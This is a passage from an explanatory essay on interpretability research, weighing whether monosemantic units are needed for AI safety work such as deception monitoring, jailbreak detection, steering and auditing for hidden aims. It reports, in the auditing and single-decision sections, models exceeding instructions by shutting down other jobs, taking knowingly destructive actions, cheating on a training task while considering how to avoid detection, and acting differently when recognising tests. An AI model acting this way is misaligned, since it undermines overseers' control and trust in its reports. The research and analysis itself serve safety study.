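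Their penalty doesn't measure how many meanings a neuron has either. The perpendicular directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) from an earlier example would fully satisfy it, even though neuron 1 responds equally to both features. So neither paper shows that giving each neuron a single meaning helps or harms performance in itself.

The toy networks are better evidence, because the experimenters knew what the features were. Limiting each neuron to one meaning affected performance differently depending on whether the network had enough neurons for all the features. The sparse language models fit this pattern too, since they needed more neurons or far more computing power to match ordinary ones. Limiting neurons to one meaning may reduce performance only slightly in a network with plenty of them, but such a network takes a lot of computing power.

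### What follows for ordinary networks

With added constraints, researchers can train small networks in which many units are far easier to interpret individually than ordinary neurons. This is a good reason to think the goal makes sense for at least some networks. It is much weaker evidence about networks trained without such constraints, because the constraints may have created the interpretable units.

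Some of the toy networks had polysemantic neurons whose workings the experimenters couldn't decipher, yet they matched the loss of the most monosemantic networks. This is a reason for caution, because two networks can do the same job equally well with very different neurons.

Gao and colleagues provided a more direct link by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The ordinary model evidently represented the type of quotation mark in some form. But they had trained the sparse model to match the ordinary one, and they reported only two such edits, the second with a weaker effect. The imitation experiment by Korznikov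 and colleagues has a similar limit. Its ordinary layer learned mixtures of sparse units because it was imitating a layer made of them, and a model trained on text has no such layer to imitate.

Arora and colleagues found that ordinary neurons form circuits as small as those made of SAE latents, so neurons may also need less decomposition than researchers once thought. The neurons still may not be monosemantic, because a neuron in a small circuit for one behaviour can have an unrelated role in another.

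In the recovery test, an SAE largely failed to find units that were there, even though the layer matched its assumptions exactly. Disagreement between SAEs trained on an ordinary network is therefore weaker evidence against natural units than it seems.

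## How much single meaning AI safety work requires

An SAE that fails to recover a network's units exactly may still be good enough for some purposes. Much of the interest in monosemanticity comes from AI safety, where researchers want to use interpretability to rule out dangerous behaviour, watch for known problems, look for unknown ones, change what a model does and explain individual decisions. Of these, only ruling out dangerous behaviour seems to require a full set of units with one meaning each.

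### Listing every feature

Elhage and colleagues explained in *Toy Models* why superposition matters for safety. They wanted to be confident that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people, and the most promising route they saw was to list all its features. Tests of behaviour cover only the inputs that someone thought to try. A list of everything from which the model builds its computations could also reveal dangers that nobody had thought of. One can set out the argument as follows:

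1. The list contains every feature that the network can represent.
2. An analyst can tell from each feature's description what it contributes to the network's behaviour.
3. Any dangerous behaviour depends on a feature, or a combination of features, that the analyst would recognise as dangerous.
4. The analyst finds nothing dangerous on the list.
5. So the network won't behave dangerously.

Elhage and colleagues claimed only that the ability to list all features is a significant step towards showing that certain kinds of circuits don't exist.

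If the units are incomplete, the first premise fails. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35 percent of the variance unexplained, and a dangerous feature could be in that unexplained part. Even a far better reconstruction could omit such a feature. Suppose a feature for planning a deception appears on one token in a million and accounts for a tenth of the variance on that token. Leaving it out would increase the unexplained share of the total variance by about one part in ten million.

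The second premise can fail if the units are divisible. An analyst might pass a latent labelled "negotiation" as harmless, although it covers both finding a compromise and misleading the other side. Dividing the units further doesn't solve the problem by itself, because parts that are harmless individually can be dangerous together. For example, latents for "the user believes this", "this is false" and "agree with the user" could together produce a deceptive answer. The analyst would then have to check combinations, and 34 million latents form about 580 trillion pairs. The third premise fails if a network can pursue an aim that no unit represents, as with the chess program that tends to bring its queen out early.

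The argument doesn't, however, require canonical units. Two different lists of units would serve equally well if both were complete and readable. A broad unit such as "arithmetic" could also stay whole if none of its parts mattered for safety. But the list must leave nothing out and its descriptions must hold on every input, which no current method comes close to achieving.

### Monitoring for a known property

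An analyst who wants to watch for one known property, such as a user's intent to cause harm, needs one reliable detector and can leave the rest of the network unexplained. The detector could be a direction that mixes dozens of features rather than a natural unit, as long as it tracks the property.

A detector with a second meaning also does less damage here than one that misses cases. If a deception detector fires on recipes too, a further check can remove the false alarms. But nothing prompts anyone to check the deceptive answers it misses.

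In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAE latents could detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained detectors on about 4,000 harmful and harmless prompts, some of which included jailbreaks (text designed to get around a model's safety training). They tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set. Some of the harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but asked only for synonyms of its key words. The researchers expected latents to do well on these unfamiliar prompts because a detector made of a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

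An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. Single latents did much worse and couldn't fit the training examples. Detectors that combined about 20 latents fit the training examples but were distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, though the researchers had expected the opposite. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

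This is partly because the SAEs lose information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations, its score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. The lost information therefore mattered most on unfamiliar prompts, where a safety monitor would need it.

This doesn't show that the latents lacked single meanings, because the basic concepts a network uses may not be the ones safety researchers want to monitor. Smith and colleagues point out that the model may not represent harmful intent as a basic concept, in which case even a perfect dictionary might have no latent for it.

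Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found much the same across 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They also made the training examples scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled, conditions in which meaningful latents might have helped. Probes built from SAE latents beat standard methods on only 2.2 percent of the datasets. When the SAE probes could use every token in a text instead of just the last, they won on 19.6 percent of a sample of 60 datasets, but this fell to 8.7 percent once the standard probes could do the same.

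One of their latents, labelled "mentions of living rooms", scored 0.99 at recognising sentences containing the phrase "living room". When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64 because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. The latent may well have a single meaning, the English phrase, but that isn't the meaning its label suggests.

### A detector with a 5 percent gap

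A detector that fires on 95 percent of a model's deceptive answers is excellent for exploration. If an analyst's sample contains three deceptive answers and the misses are random, the chance that the detector misses all three is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. The analyst will almost certainly learn that the model sometimes deceives people.

As a guarantee, the same detector is poor. Its chance of catching every one of 100 deceptive answers is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent.

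Systematic misses are worse than random ones, and latents often have them, either because a more specific latent has absorbed some of the cases or because the cases are in another language. If the missing 5 percent are all the answers in French, the detector will never protect a French speaker, although its detection rate on mostly English test text would still be 95 percent. Anyone who discovered this gap could exploit it every time. Adding a second detector that missed a random 5 percent of cases would cut the overall miss rate to 0.25 percent, but adding one with the same gap would not reduce it at all.

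### Steering and editing

An analyst who steers or edits a model needs a unit with one causal role, so that changing it has the intended effect and few others. The inputs that activate the unit matter less for this purpose.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering concepts, using 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from published automatic labels of SAE latents. In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while the researchers pushed its activations along a direction for the concept. A language model then gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any grade makes the score zero.

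| Method | Detection (guessing = 0.5) | Steering (maximum = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | Not tested | 0.62 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |

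(The fourth method subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from those on texts with it.)

The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst tools for steering. Choosing SAE latents with labelled examples greatly improved detection but not steering. A unit that tracks a concept reliably therefore may not be useful for changing it, as one would expect if what activates a unit can differ from how the network uses it. Every steering method also had side effects, and the model followed its instructions less well the more strongly the researchers steered it.

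Poor labels explain some of the SAEs' weakness. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched latents for Gemma 2 9B with user-assigned topic tags from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With the best matches, SAE steering scored close to LoRA on the same benchmark but below prompting. They selected latents partly by how steering with them changed the output, but dropping that step made little difference, so good labels for what activates a latent can sometimes predict its effects.

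However, Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most 50 of these matches for each site and layer, from an SAE with about 131,000 latents, and the tags were simple topics such as baseball. The result shows that some latents, but not necessarily most, are useful for steering. They describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to a model, which makes it more useful in research than in a product.

*AxBench* is also an imperfect guide to safety because it rewards adding a concept to an answer. Safety work more often involves suppressing something, perhaps while a user is trying to override the model's instructions, and prompting may then lose its advantage. But Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which holding SAE latents at fixed values was less effective than existing methods at making a model forget knowledge about bioweapons.

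### Auditing for unknown aims

An audit looks for problems that nobody has specified in advance, such as a hidden aim. The units an auditor uses only have to supply useful leads, because the auditor can check each lead by other means. A latent that has two meanings, or that misses some cases of its concept, can still point to the right transcripts.

After its own results and similar ones on probing and steering, Google DeepMind's team lowered the priority of basic SAE research. Smith and colleagues wrote that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably invested too much in them. They still expected SAEs to help explore unexplained failures, and pointed to a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues on auditing a model with a hidden objective.

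The DeepMind researchers found SAEs useful for exploration in their own experiment. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because the harmless prompts included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions. Removing such accidental differences probably improved the linear probe too, so the comparison somewhat understates what the SAEs contributed.

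Simpler methods can lead to similar discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent that helped tell AI-written from human text fired mainly on punctuation. It helped because the AI-written texts in their dataset were more likely to end in a full stop. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it also responded most to punctuation.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs have a mixed record because they suit some tasks better than others. In the tasks where SAEs do badly, someone names a concept and the method has to detect it or steer towards it. Other methods can learn such a concept directly from labelled examples, while an SAE's reconstruction has already lost some information. SAEs do better when the task is to find the concept, as when researchers ask which properties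 of a headline predict how many readers will click on it.

This distinction fits the results well. The punctuation example weakens it only a little, because the ordinary probe needed texts already sorted into two sets, and an auditor looking for an unknown aim has no such sets. Peng, Movva and colleagues also accept that SAEs are beginning to do better with known concepts.

Disagreement between SAEs may even help discovery, because different training runs find partly different latents, so an auditor who uses several SAEs will get more leads. For the same reason, an auditor who finds nothing has only weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

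Anthropic has used interpretability in this exploratory way for its 2026 models. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on its methods, describes an SAE for Claude Mythos Preview with latents labelled "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Early versions of this model sometimes exceeded their instructions. For example, when asked to end one evaluation job, the model also shut down others. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic's tools also found features related to concealment and avoiding suspicion. Anthropic is still developing SAEs, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) present a new variant.

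An audit may not need units at all. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* are models trained to describe activations in ordinary sentences. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and these descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible without first dividing the activations into parts with one meaning each.

### Explaining a single decision

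To explain one of a model's decisions, an analyst needs units that are readable in that context. If a direction means one thing in prose and another in code, an analyst studying one paragraph of prose can ignore its use in code.

Safety researchers may not be able to tell from the label "strategic manipulation" whether a latent fired because the model was planning to manipulate someone or because it was reading about manipulation. The surrounding text often shows which is more likely, and researchers can change the latent's activation to test whether it influenced what the model did next.

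The system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's safety report on the model, reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. In another case, Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and Anthropic reports that descriptions of its activations revealed thoughts about how to avoid detection. Interpretations like these can be right about one episode even if the same activations mean something else in other contexts. They can also be fluent but wrong, so they need independent support.

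### Assurance on unfamiliar inputs

Defenders of monosemanticity can reply that methods which work without it may fail when inputs change. A probe that mixes many features will do well as long as those features occur together in the usual way. On unfamiliar inputs they may not, and someone who doesn't know what the probe responds to can't predict when this will happen. Elhage and colleagues made a similar point about analysing a network on one narrow kind of text at a time, arguing that useful statements about safety need explanations that hold for all inputs, including ones unlike the training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also warns that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

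More testing can't fully replace such understanding. If a detector catches all 300 deceptive answers in a random test sample, one can be about 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent of deceptive answers from the same source. The test doesn't limit how many it might miss elsewhere. This problem is worse with advanced models, which may act differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 recognises tests at significant rates, and its output doesn't always show this. The situations that matter most may therefore be hard to reproduce in a test.

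The DeepMind experiment is evidence against part of this reply. The linear probe, which could mix any number of features, performed almost perfectly on new jailbreaks, while the supposedly cleaner latents did worse. So current SAE latents don't seem to be a safer basis for a detector. The experiment is weaker evidence about ideal units, because the SAEs had lost relevant information. It also used only two new jailbreaks, a small sample of what attackers might invent.

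The defenders seem right that a guarantee for unfamiliar inputs requires knowing how a detector works, not just how well it has scored. But that doesn't quite mean each unit must have a single meaning. The "living room" latent probably had one meaning and still failed in French. A set of latents for the phrase in different languages could cover the concept completely, although none of them would represent it alone. A guarantee could even rely on a unit with two meanings if the analyst knew both and could tell them apart, but it couldn't rely on a unit with one meaning if the analyst's description of it was wrong.

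## Goals that could replace strict monosemanticity

An analyst who knows both meanings of a unit can still use it, so giving every unit a single meaning isn't the only goal worth pursuing. The seven days of the week are a good test case for the alternatives, because several research groups have studied how language models represent them. In a suitable plane of activation space, the days lie near seven points around a circle, in calendar order:

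$$\text{day } k = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right), \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, 6$$

One can describe these points with seven latents (one per day), a single circle on which the angle gives the day, or a single variable $k$ that returns to 0 after 6, as in modular arithmetic. All three descriptions reproduce the points exactly, so the activations alone give no reason to prefer one.

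### An interpretable coordinate system

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* keeps monosemanticity but makes it one of five requirements on a whole dictionary. The analyst first fixes a list of concepts at a stated level of detail. The dictionary then has to meet these conditions:

1. No two units stand for the same concept.
2. Every concept on the list has a unit.
3. No unit stands for more than one concept.
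4. No unit goes unused.
5. Only a few units are active on any input.

The first four conditions together require a one-to-one match between concepts and units. The fifth is for the reader, who couldn't follow an explanation with a thousand terms. The paper calls such a dictionary an atomic interpretable unit basis, where "atomic" means only that the analyst doesn't divide the units further in a given explanation.

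This goal addresses the objection that a dictionary can have gaps or duplicates even if each of its latents has one meaning. Adopting it means giving up the claim that the units are the network's own. If the list contains the seven days, seven latents can meet all five conditions, but the two coordinates of the circle can't, because each coordinate helps represent several days. If the list contains only "day of the week", six of the seven latents are redundant.

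Nobody has a full list of concepts for a language model, so the researchers used indirect measures, such as reconstruction error for completeness. To measure monosemanticity, they had a language model read a description of a latent and rank three texts by how strongly they activate that latent. Guessing would give the right order 17 percent of the time. They applied this test to more than 600 SAEs and compared latents by their average share of the total activation. The quarter of latents with the largest share scored 61.8 percent, and the rest scored 64.1 percent. In the median SAE, the latents with the largest share also had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent.

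The difference in interpretability is small, and two of the seven types of SAE didn't show it. But a similar deficit appeared in artificial data with known concepts, so the language model that did the ranking isn't the only cause. The difference matters because, in the median SAE, the ten latents that fire most often supply 7.8 percent of the activation on an input, even though the dictionaries contain thousands of latents.

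Near-duplicates don't always fire together. In one SAE, a latent for "the" fired on 316 tokens and a latent for possessives such as "whose" fired on 57, but only seven tokens activated both. Adding either latent's direction to the activations changed the model's predictions in nearly the same way. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* calls this feature sharding. It could also produce one "Monday" latent for appointments and another for news reports, each of which would look monosemantic by itself. Whether such a pair is redundant still depends on the list. If the list has separate entries for articles and possessives, both latents in the real example are needed.

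### Units larger than one direction

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) allows a feature to have several dimensions if it doesn't reduce to smaller features. A feature is reducible if some choice of axes splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that are never active together, as separate directions for dog breeds would be. The coordinates of the weekday circle aren't independent. If the first is 0.62, for example, only two of the seven days are possible.

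Larger units address the objection that one can keep dividing a continuous range, such as the angle of a curve, into narrower latents. But the analyst can no longer label each direction separately and has to interpret positions within the unit.

To find such units, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar directions. In some groups from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week or the months formed a circle. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is". In early layers, they moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. This changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation vector, which is good evidence that the models use the position on the circle.

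The points on the circle between the days might also be meaningful. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) drew a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days in a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's answer passed through the days in order when they moved the activations along this curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours when they moved them in a straight line.

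But Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found little sign that the space between the days means anything. They moved the activations around the circle in the second layer, before most of the model's computation. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Phrases like "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" mostly moved the activations towards the centre of the circle, not around it. Moving the activations halfway to the next day shifted a train's predicted departure time by only about a minute, while an equally large push at right angles to the plane shifted it by one to two hours.

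Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle. They caution that having the names of the days among the possible outputs explains part of the step-like pattern, and that continuous concepts, such as colour, may behave differently. If they are right, the plane is part of the network's representation, but the curve through it is partly added by the analyst. Their result also weakens the argument that the circle is irreducible. On a strict reading of the definition, seven isolated points are reducible, because any two of the days lie on a one-dimensional line. In practice, Engels and colleagues use a softer measure that treats reducibility as a matter of degree.

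*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), extends the idea to any curved surface, or manifold. It assumes, without claiming to establish, that an activation vector is a sum of points, one from each of a few active surfaces. An SAE captures a surface if one small, fixed group of latents can rebuild every point on it within a set error. It can also cover the surface with many latents that each respond to one region. In the paper's experiments, SAEs tended to do some of both, with many redundant latents. This could be one reason SAEs trained with different seeds learn different latents.

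The main danger is that a larger unit may hide several meanings. An entire layer is also a subspace, but calling it one unit would explain nothing. The test for irreducibility prevents some such mergers, but it uses only statistics, so two properties that always occurred together in the data could pass as one feature even if later layers used them separately.

The weekday circle shows how a unit can contain a second variable. Along the direction midway between Saturday and Sunday, those two days have a value of 0.90, Friday and Monday have 0.22, and the other three days are negative. A later layer could detect weekends by checking whether this value exceeds 0.5. "Day of the week" would still be a correct label for the circle, but it wouldn't show that part of the network uses the circle only to detect weekends.

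### Matching the variables of an algorithm

Causal abstraction doesn't require every unit to have a meaning. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, present it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. The analyst proposes an algorithm and looks for parts of the network that behave like its variables. To test one variable, the analyst does the following:

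1. Run the network on two inputs.
2. Take the part that supposedly holds the variable in the second run and put it into the first run.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm.
4. Check whether the network and the algorithm give the same output.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. This approach answers the objection that concepts have no fixed level of detail, because the algorithm specifies which distinctions matter. It also suits units whose meaning depends on how the network uses them, such as the loop counter. But someone has to think of the algorithm first, and a successful match covers only the behaviour the algorithm describes.

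Suppose the question is "What day is three days after Friday?", with Monday as day 1 and Friday as day 5. One algorithm uses modular arithmetic to go around the circle of weekdays from 5 to 1. Another computes the ordinary sum, 8, and then converts it to Monday. Both always give the same answer, so an analyst can only tell them apart by the intermediate variable.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B computes the ordinary sum for questions like "six months after August" (8 + 6 = 14). They copied the contents of the subspace that held this result into a plain addition problem. The model tended to answer 14, and sometimes 114, rather than the 2 one might expect if it had already converted the sum to February. Over 60 percent of such swaps between months and addition gave the predicted sum, counting answers that were 100 too high, and none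 gave a month. Weekdays and hours gave similar results.

Most of this addition takes place in 28 neurons of one layer, and the model uses the same neurons for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. A circle for the answer appears only several layers later. The model can therefore store the starting day on a circle without using the circle to add. Inferring the algorithm from the shape of the representation would have led to the wrong conclusion that the model uses modular arithmetic.

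Such a test means little if the analyst may use any mapping between the network and the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task. The possible inputs must be countable, every layer must keep all the information about the input, and every layer must still be able to produce any output. The network also needs enough room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Since the activations still identify the input, a complicated enough mapping can compute the values the algorithm's variables would take. For the question about Friday, such mappings could extract both 1 and 8 from the same activations, so both algorithms would pass.

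This can happen in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". With flexible mappings, their algorithm for this task perfectly matched language models with random weights. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model. The researchers measured accuracy on held-out examples, so testing a mapping on more examples of the same kind isn't a sufficient safeguard.

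Requiring a linear mapping reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Parasite Features* (2026) showed that even linear mappings can combine causally unrelated features into something that behaves like the proposed variable. With more flexible mappings, the gender of a sentence's subject could appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

Causal abstraction therefore needs a limit on the mapping, and choosing one requires an assumption about how networks encode information, so it does not avoid the question of what counts as a feature. Testing a mapping on a different task is a stronger check than testing it on more examples of the same task. Feucht and colleagues trained probes only on addition and used them to change the model's answers about weekdays, months and hours. This transfer is hard to explain if the shared sum is an artefact of the mapping, though they had to amplify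 the signal tenfold.

### Descriptions at several scales

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes an approach to neural networks similar to renormalisation, a family of methods for moving from detailed descriptions to coarser ones while keeping the predictions that matter. A coarser description of a gas, for example, gives its temperature and pressure without tracking every molecule.

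The analyst supplies a set of features, a scale that orders them from coarse to fine, a cutoff on that scale, a quantity to predict and an acceptable error. The method should return a smaller set of features, ranked by how much they matter for the prediction, and a bound on the effect of everything it left out. If $X$ is the quantity, $\mathbf{a}$ the activations and $\varepsilon$ the acceptable error, the bound would say roughly that

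$$|X(\mathbf{a} + \boldsymbol{\delta}) - X(\mathbf{a})| \le \varepsilon$$

for any allowed change $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ that affects only the neglected details.

Letting the analyst set an error limit answers the granularity argument without choosing one correct level of detail. Suppose a network estimates the chance that an office is open as 95 percent from Monday to Thursday, 90 percent on Friday and 5 percent at weekends. A coarse description with only "workday" and "weekend" would use the average of 94 percent for all workdays, so its largest error would be four percentage points, on Fridays. That is good enough if the analyst accepts errors of five points, but if the limit is two, Friday needs its own value.

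Minimum description length also offers a rule for choosing the level of detail, but it selects one level for a dataset. Hierarchical SAEs provide several levels but don't bound what the coarser ones leave out. A safety guarantee would need such a bound to cover details that the analyst never examined. Scale-aware interpretability gives up the idea of a single list of basic units in exchange for this bound.

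However, it is still a research agenda. Greenspan and colleagues don't claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict sense used in physics, and they expect to establish such bounds first in toy models. Nobody knows which scale is natural for a network, or whether its fine details have limited effects. In Llama's addition mechanism, two neurons mainly track whether the sum is odd or even, which seems a fine detail compared with the sum's approximate size. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just those two neurons, the model gave more probability to neighbouring wrong months.

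### Choosing units by success on a task

The least demanding goal is to choose whatever units work best for a given purpose. The analyst fixes a task and a measure of success, then compares the candidates on held-out examples. This approach doesn't require the network to have natural parts, so the objections to such parts don't apply. Williams and colleagues defend a version of this view called explanatory pluralism, which holds that researchers may need several models that divide a system in different ways.

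For weekdays, different tasks call for different units. One probe may be enough to detect that a text mentions a day. Changing Tuesday to Thursday requires control over the position in the plane. To explain the model's mistakes, an analyst needs the sum that the model computes before converting it to a day. Llama's errors on these questions come mostly from cases where the answer runs past the end of the cycle. Feucht and colleagues took month questions that the model had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", and moved its intermediate result into an addition problem. In 63 percent of these tests, the model gave the right sum, which is 30 for this example. In those cases it had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month, which neither seven latents nor a circle would show.

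The main worry is that success on one task may not carry over to another. Some linear probes, for example, detect well but steer badly. Joshi and colleagues point to circuits whose removal suppresses a behaviour on test prompts but which are unreliable on other inputs. Similarly, the weekday curve steers the model smoothly in a late layer, so an analyst who judged units by smooth steering there would choose it. But the same kind of curve produces abrupt steps in the second layer.

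Joshi and colleagues accept task-based evaluation, but they want researchers to state what they measured, which changes to the network they tried and which rival explanations the evidence can't distinguish. The remaining ambiguity is harmless if an analyst only wants to reconstruct the seven weekday points, because either seven latents or a plane will work. It matters if the analyst wants to predict how the model adds three days to Friday, because changing the intermediate result would have different effects under the two algorithms.

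### How the goals compare

The goals differ in what the analyst has to decide and in how far the result applies beyond one task.

| Goal | Dependence on the analyst | Dependence on the task | Dependence on grain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable coordinate system | High: the analyst lists the concepts | Low once the list is fixed | The list sets it |
| Larger units | Moderate: the analyst chooses how to group directions and which shapes to fit | Low | Lower for continuous ranges, but the unit's size is a choice |
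| Causal abstraction | High: the analyst proposes the algorithm and limits the mapping | High | The algorithm's variables set it |
| Several scales | Moderate: the analyst chooses the scale and the allowed error | High: the bound covers chosen quantities | Several grains, with bounds between them |
| Success on a task | Moderate: the analyst chooses the measure and the candidates | Complete | Whichever grain works best |

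Researchers can also combine these goals, and the weekday example shows why that would help. Searching for larger units revealed the circle without anyone having to propose an algorithm, but it couldn't show how the model adds days. Researchers identified the sum through causal abstraction, but only because someone thought to compare ordinary addition with modular arithmetic. When nobody understands a behaviour well enough to propose an algorithm, researchers would probably have to start with larger units or a dictionary of latents, then use what they find to choose which algorithms to test.
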